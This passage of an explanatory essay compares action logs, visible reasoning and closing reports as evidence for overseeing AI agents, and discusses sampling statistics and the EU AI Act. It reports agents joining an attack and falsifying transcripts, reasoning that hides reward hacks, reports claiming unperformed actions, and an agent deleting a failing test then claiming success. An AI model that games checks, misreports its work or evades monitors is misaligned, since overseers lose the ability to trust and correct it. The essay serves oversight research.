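An overseer who looked only at the scores could have missed all of this. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything, and METR understands that the scoring software would have accepted the codes. The scores would have recorded a success on a task that nobody could do, and they did not record an attack on another company.

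The transcripts were much more revealing. METR examined about 1,300 of them, including the agents' full reasoning, and found that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own safeguard after the event, but METR's findings make the claim plausible.

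The case also shows how evidence of activity can become unreliable. The agents wrongly expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly, so they put a lot of work into making the transcripts look right. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Employees who know that software is counting their mouse movements have the same incentive to make their activity look right.

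METR could not fully check the evidence behind its own account. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to use AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of them, and the data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted.

### Rewarding answers or steps in training

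Developers also choose between rewarding results and rewarding activity when they train a model. They can reward it for a correct final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or for each correct step, which is called process supervision. Under process supervision, a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake gets less reward than one with no mistakes.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared a model rewarded only for its answers with one trained on worked solutions. The two models got about the same number of school-level word problems right, so someone who marked only the answers could not have told them apart. But about 20% of the first model's right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with about 11% of the second's.

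A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps, and the researchers used the labels to train a second model to pick the best of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, while a model trained only on whether the final answers were right did so for 72.4%. A label on the final answer doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong, and it counts a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer.

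Developers nevertheless moved towards rewarding results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by checking its final answers with simple rules. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found that they were hard to define and mark, and that the model being trained learned to exploit the model marking them. Mathematics fits the situation in which Ouchi recommended measuring output, because answers are easy to check but nobody can write down the steps that lead to a new proof.

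Rewarding R1-Zero for its answers led to reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read, but the model performed slightly worse.

Trying to fix this by rewarding reasoning that reads well can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a step is right or wrong whatever led the model to write it. The comparisons in 2022 and 2023 measured whether the steps were correct, but not whether they were faithful, since a model can write a flawless proof that played little part in how it found the answer.

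### When the reasoning omits the reason

The best-known test of faithfulness is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

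Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. The reasoning that left it out was usually longer, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would usually have been wrong. Claude's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens (short units of text) when it left out the hint and 1,440 when it mentioned it.

The researchers also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to use the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

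An agent's reasoning can reveal a habit even when it is poor evidence about any single answer, but only if the agent doesn't consistently leave the same thing out. If an agent takes the same kind of shortcut in ten tasks and mentions it in its reasoning a quarter of the time, independently in each task, the overseer has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If the agent mentions it only 2% of the time, the chance is 18%.

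A hint also makes a question easier, so the model may not need its written reasoning to answer it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning should reveal more when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. The paper calls monitoring this reasoning promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. An agent planning a complicated attack probably has to write down some of its plan, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did.

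Later research supports this argument but limits it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be much more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's reasoning can omit important influences even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. Those experiments tested harmless behaviour in models of at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to an agent with something serious to hide.

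Visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still found the reasoning legible and informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the decline will continue as models become more intelligent, partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

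The UK government's AI Security Institute has found the same in its own tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Yet the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning for now. Techniques that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words are promising but not mature enough to do so.

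An overseer who learned in 2025 how much to trust an agent's reasoning may therefore trust it too much now. The reasoning is still worth reading, even if it reveals fewer problems than it did then, as long as no other source reveals the same ones.

Most of this research concerns reasoning that ordinary users never see. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any recorded reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters, about half a line of text. AI developers usually have the full reasoning, but their customers often have a summary, which can lose information even when the full reasoning is faithful.

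### What agents put in their reports

Developers often rely on the report an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the logs and found that the reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. They also gave a language model each report alone and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log, and it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

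Leaving things out isn't dishonest in itself, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The reports' emphasis is more of a problem. About a third of their claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug or a passed test, and an outcome claim is only as reliable as the check behind it. In one session, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push command. In another, it reported opening a request for colleagues to review its code, but the log showed only that it had looked at existing files and test runs.

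Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-checked 99 claims that a simple text search had failed to match to an action, and found support in the log for only 36. The supported share of all claims is probably higher, because these 99 exclude the claims that the search did match.

The plans were no more reliable. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their stated steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A reader who sees that the report matches the plan may therefore feel reassured in precisely the sessions where the agent did something else.

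However, departing from the plan had no detectable relationship with whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Such changes are a rough measure of quality, because people also change good code, but the result suggests that an overseer shouldn't mark an agent down for improvising. Under the informativeness principle, the overseer would give this part of the trace little or no weight.

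Serious misreporting seems to be much rarer than omission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them from the same public collection, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2%. At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would have one such session about every five days.

In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and then reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its report. An overseer could have found the deletion by reading the reasoning or by checking whether any tests were missing.

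Asking the agent what it did may not help. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models cheated in a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Logs, reasoning and reports compared

As evidence of what an agent did, the log should come first, the displayed reasoning second and the closing report last.

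| Record | Who or what produces it | Most useful for finding out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action log** | The software around the agent | What the agent did | Long, and silent about motives |
| **Displayed reasoning** | The model, while working | Why it acted, and what it may do next | Can omit real influences, and users may see only a summary |
| **Closing report** | The model, after working | Which results it claims | Omits most actions and may claim checks that never happened |

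The agent doesn't write the log, but this is an advantage only if the agent can't alter it either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's collection of cases from before the Hugging Face attack, includes 25 in which agents both overstepped their instructions and deceived someone. In these cases, no agent effectively erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The falsified transcripts in July are a reason not to assume that this will always be true.

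An unaltered log can also be wrong about the result, because it records what the agent tried to do, and the attempt may have failed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe one such case, a pizza order with a missing item.

An agent's reasoning is more useful than its action log when the overseer wants to know its intentions. In the log, a command that deletes a file looks the same whether the agent thinks the file is useless or wants to hide a failed test. Reasoning also comes before the action, which gives a monitor a chance to stop it. For these purposes, an unfaithful reasoning trace is worse than none, because a legitimate-sounding reason can make a suspicious command look innocent.

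The closing report is still useful as a list of claims to check. Agreement with the log is better evidence for a claim than agreement with the model's reasoning, because the log comes from a different source. The same model wrote the report and the reasoning, and it may have made the same mistake in both.

### More activity, few more results

An accurate log can still mislead an overseer who only counts its entries. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures describe the same programmers, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

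The extra code may still have been useful. Releasing software also takes testing, review and decisions about what to build, and these may not have become any faster. Each release might also contain more than before, though one might then expect more people to download it. But a manager who judged the benefit of AI by the amount of coding would have overestimated it several times over.

He and colleagues found a more favourable result in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published in July 2026. They followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The extra work was therefore not obviously careless, though a critic of such targets would have predicted that it would be.

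Reversals are a narrow measure of quality, however, because programmers reverse a change when it causes trouble but may leave a pointless one alone for years. Also, if the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversals about doubles too, and each one takes up somebody's time. Because the firm had set a target for output, some developers may have split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the number of changes without adding anything to the product.

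## Designing oversight around results and process

A firm that measures value by the number of proposed code changes builds visibility bias into its oversight. People who oversee AI agents can make the same mistake by approving every step, reading only summaries or choosing the agents that look most diligent. Researchers have observed some of these mistakes, but others are inferred from related evidence.

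### How visible activity could distort oversight

An agent that asks permission before every step appears to be closely supervised, even if the person approving the requests gives them little thought. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims that people start rubber-stamping when they have to approve many decisions, but it offers no measurement. Researchers have observed individual cases, such as a software practitioner who often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. The rise in automatic approval among experienced users of Claude Code fits the inference that most people would do the same, but doesn't prove it.

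The claim that dashboards counting an agent's actions are dangerous is also an inference. Demirer, Musolff and Yang observed coding activity rising much faster than software releases, so a dashboard of that activity would have exaggerated the benefit of AI. They didn't test whether such a dashboard misleads managers.

People can make mistakes when they review work by reading summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed people accepting wrong answers because a summary made the process look reasonable.

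Overseers might also select agents for looking diligent. Visitors to compar:IA preferred answers that appeared gradually to the same text shown all at once, so a developer who chose models by such votes could reward the way answers are displayed. This is an inference, because the study did not examine whether the votes affected any developer's decisions.

AI reviewers could push selection the other way, towards agents that show less of what they did. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked whether work complied with rules, with the evidence of any error always in view. Across 4,551 judgements, elaborate traces did not make the models miss errors, but made some models confidently reject correct work.

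### Estimating how much accepted work is faulty

An overseer can learn how much to rely on reviewers by checking some of the work they accept. Suppose AI agents finish 1,000 tasks, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers read the traces to decide which tasks to accept.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| **Rejected** | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

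Of the 870 accepted tasks, 60 (6.9%) are faulty. Reading the traces helped somewhat, since 10% would have been faulty if the reviewers had accepted everything. But the overseer knows only that the reviewers accepted 870 tasks and rejected 130.

To estimate the 6.9%, the overseer can pick 100 accepted tasks at random and check each result independently, for example by redoing a calculation from the original prices. Such a sample will contain about seven faulty tasks on average. If it contains exactly seven, the estimate is 7%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of rates that fit this finding:

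(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the faulty share of the sample (0.07), n is the number of checks (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, or roughly 30 to 120 faulty tasks among the 870. Halving its width takes about four times as many checks. For example, finding 28 faults in 400 checks would give an interval of 4.9% to 9.9%.

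The overseer should compare this interval with the fault rate they had assumed. If they believed that 98% of accepted work was sound, they have been relying on it too much, because a fault rate of 2% lies below the interval. They have no reason yet to revise a belief that 95% was sound.

How much the overseer should rely on the reviewers also depends on how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose each missed fault wastes 300 minutes, while an independent check takes 10 minutes and finds every fault. At a fault rate of 7%, leaving an accepted task unchecked wastes 21 minutes on average (0.07 × 300), so the overseer should check every accepted task. This holds even at the bottom of the interval, where the average loss is just over 10 minutes. If a check takes 30 minutes, relying on the reviewers wastes less time at the best estimate of the fault rate. But at the top of the interval the average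 loss is 41 minutes, so the overseer should take a larger sample before deciding.

The approval rate can't replace these checks. The reviewers approved 87% of tasks, but they could have reached that rate by accepting 870 at random, which would leave about 10% of the accepted tasks faulty, or by rejecting all 100 faulty tasks and 30 sound ones, which would leave none faulty.

Confidence ratings are little better. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a defect were usually confident in their judgment. Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated their own scores whether or not they saw the AI's reasoning. An overseer could still use low confidence to choose which tasks to check first, but only after independent checks have shown that faults are more common when confidence is low.

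The overseer should also check some rejected tasks, because a reviewer can look better just by rejecting more. If a reviewer becomes stricter without getting better at telling faulty work from sound, and so rejects 180 sound tasks instead of 90, the usual statistical model of detection predicts that they will catch about 57 faulty ones instead of 40. The share of accepted work that is faulty falls from 6.9% to 5.6%, but the reviewer rejects twice as much sound work. *Beyond Accuracy* traced the effect it found to this kind of strictness, which overseers cannot detect from a single accuracy score.

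### Remedies and the evidence for them

Overseers can make themselves harder to persuade with a reasonable-looking process by writing down what counts as acceptable before the agent starts. For the museum task, they might require current prices from the museum's own website and a total for five visits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer was subjective and shifted as the agent worked, and some people changed the plan after seeing the agent's final answer. In their second study, a display that listed requirements, called the Specification, revealed the most errors, but the researchers did not test criteria that users had fixed in advance.

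Changing the criteria can still be sensible. In the recipe task, three attempts gave reasonable answers by a route the researchers had not expected, although the lists were incomplete. Overseers should therefore record any change to the criteria, so they can later tell whether they had a good reason for it or were just fitting the criteria to the answer.

Overseers can also judge the result before they read the trace. If they read the trace first, its errors may influence their judgement of the result. Recording a verdict before and after reading the trace would show how often it changes an overseer's mind, and independent checks would show whether those changes make the verdicts more accurate.

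The evidence for checking the result before reading the trace is indirect. Looking in the basket first would have helped the participant who believed the log of the pizza order. But people in the same research felt lost when a display separated the answer from the process that led to it, so overseers should still read the trace afterwards.

Asking people to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation has more direct support. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls this the best-studied structural remedy for overreliance. It cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that this step reduced overreliance, but that people preferred and trusted designs without it. A company that chooses oversight tools by user satisfaction may therefore reject an effective one.

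Making a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation does not fully protect people from being swayed by its reasoning. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, everyone first decided alone, and visible reasoning still drew their final decisions towards the AI's recommendation. Fernandes and colleagues recommend prompting users to reason first. Their full-trace group had a button meant to encourage people to form a tentative answer of their own, but that group scored lowest and overestimated its scores most. This is only weak evidence against prompting users to reason first, because people could press the button without thinking of an answer, and the group also used a different model.

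For long tasks, working out the answer first can mean doing the whole job. A rough estimate takes less time but reveals only large mistakes.

Checking a sample of outcomes doesn't require changing how people think. Ctrip did this to compare the quality of calls taken at home and in the office. Sampling is statistically sound, but overseers may not act on what they learn from it, as the *PaperTrail* experiment suggested. It may help to decide beforehand what fault rate will trigger more checking.

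An overseer can also test reviewers by planting tasks with known errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes having overseers monitor a system for a set time and measuring whether they notice faulty outputs, but it reports no trial. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%.

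The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Park and colleagues found that people notice contradictions much more often than missing steps, so a test made up of contradictions would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people in the coding experiment caught more silent defects just after a visible failure. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the work.

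### When to watch the process

Checking the result comes too late when nobody can undo the action. Magentic-UI therefore asks for approval before any irreversible action, such as a payment. This is easier to justify than asking before every step, because an overseer who sees only a few requests has time to read them.

Random sampling also gives little protection against rare disasters. If one task in 1,000 does severe damage, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no such task (0.999¹⁰⁰). An overseer would do better to limit what the agent can do, or to use software that checks every action and blocks the dangerous ones.

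Watching the process also matters when nobody can measure the result, as in Ouchi's research laboratory, or when people can measure it but disagree about what the measurement means. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose maker considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the maker's test, but the overseer may still judge the process fair. EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the maker's threshold. Nobody can settle the question from the figures alone, so someone also has to examine how the system chose the candidates.

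Suspected cheating is another reason to read logs and reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, rechecking the scores would not have helped, because the scoring software would have accepted the improperly obtained codes. Success at a task that should be impossible is a good reason to read the agent's logs and reasoning. Without such a warning, how often overseers should check depends on the agent, since some models cheated far more than others in Gray Swan's tests.

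### Slow, expensive and open to gaming

Outcome checks also have disadvantages. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that testing overseers properly takes a lot of money and expertise, and that the findings may not apply in other settings.

Sampling reduces the time spent on independent checks. At 30 minutes each, 100 checks take 50 hours, while reading 1,000 traces at five minutes each takes about 83. Reviewers caught 40 faulty tasks by reading the traces, but the sample would find only about seven of the 60 they missed. The sample is mainly useful for showing whether reading the traces works well enough.

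Delay matters less when an overseer is deciding how far to rely on an agent than when they need to stop a particular mistake. Last month's checks can guide that decision this month if the agent and the kind of work are the same. After an update to the model, the overseer needs to check a new sample of work. If a result takes years to appear, sampling doesn't solve the problem, so the overseer has to rely on the process or on expert judgement.

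Gaming is harder to prevent. An agent that can predict a check may aim only to pass it, and a program with a serious defect can still pass a basic test. If the overseer chooses which tasks to check only after the work is finished, the agent can't limit its care to those tasks. The checks should also use evidence that the agent did not produce, such as original documents or tests written by someone else.

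A random sample still can't reveal faults that the check itself misses. If an independent check detects only 80% of faults, finding seven in a sample suggests the sample contains about nine. Training an agent to pass the checks may increase the share of faults they miss, because the agent may learn what the checks overlook. Developers should keep some checks out of training.

### What the EU AI Act requires

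The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. An agent that shops or writes ordinary software will usually fall outside this category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must monitor them and generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

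Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. But it mentions only awareness of automation bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will just issue a warning. They argue that providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. The Act explicitly makes providers responsible for overseers' awareness, although deployers control many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. A provider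 that tries too hard to prevent automation bias could also lead overseers to reject good output.

None of these three articles applies yet at the end of 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

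The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices and rules for general-purpose AI models. EU data protection law also restricts decisions about people that involve no human judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that in a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the decision to grant a loan rested decisively on the automated score, not just whether a person formally made it. On that approach, an employee's approval does not make the decision human if they approve whatever the score recommends.

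### Whether the law rewards visible checking

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

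An experiment that Green ran with Yiling Chen supports the first part of this argument. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it, participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in them. Real overseers may know more than these participants, but they may also have less time. Green says they are often "on a tight schedule", according to Noor Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

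Green also warns that figures on how often people agree with or override an algorithm give only the appearance of quality control. Like the 87% approval rate, they don't show whether people were right to agree or override.

The AI Act could encourage organisations to collect evidence of this kind. Langer and colleagues imagine a checklist of whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An organisation could meet every item while its overseers missed most errors. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, advises companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight and recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Such evidence is more useful than a chart, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

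The rules for identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces, come closer to requiring an outcome check. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 12 requires the system to log who they were. The log can therefore show that two people signed off on the match, but not that either examined it carefully.

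More detailed logs may not solve this problem. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record technical events and leave out how people exercise oversight, so organisations should also record how people and AI interact. Such records could help explain why oversight failed. But they have the same limits as keystroke counts for measuring whether oversight works, because an attentive reviewer and a careless one may leave similar records.

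Supporters of human oversight accept some of Green's criticism but think better design can address it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who sees only an agent's closing report lacks the relevant information, and one who mainly wants to clear a backlog may have the wrong intentions.

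Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. They propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and dividing the work between people. In their example of software that checks brain scans for bleeding, radiologists review individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for changes in the system's performance. Dividing the work this way partly answers Green's point about tight schedules, because the reviewer of each case is no longer the only safeguard. But Gaube and colleagues offer a framework without evidence that such an arrangement reduces harm.

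The disagreement is partly about who should have to provide that evidence, and when. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to review their case. Under the AI Act, the question may come up only after something has gone wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Proof usually takes many decisions with a known right answer for each, and recreating the conditions afterwards would probably be too expensive. An organisation that had sampled results or planted errors all along would already have some of this evidence.

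Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing overseers when its results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear pass to the organisations whose overseers miss the most errors, so regulators would also need to test overseers at a random sample of those that pass.
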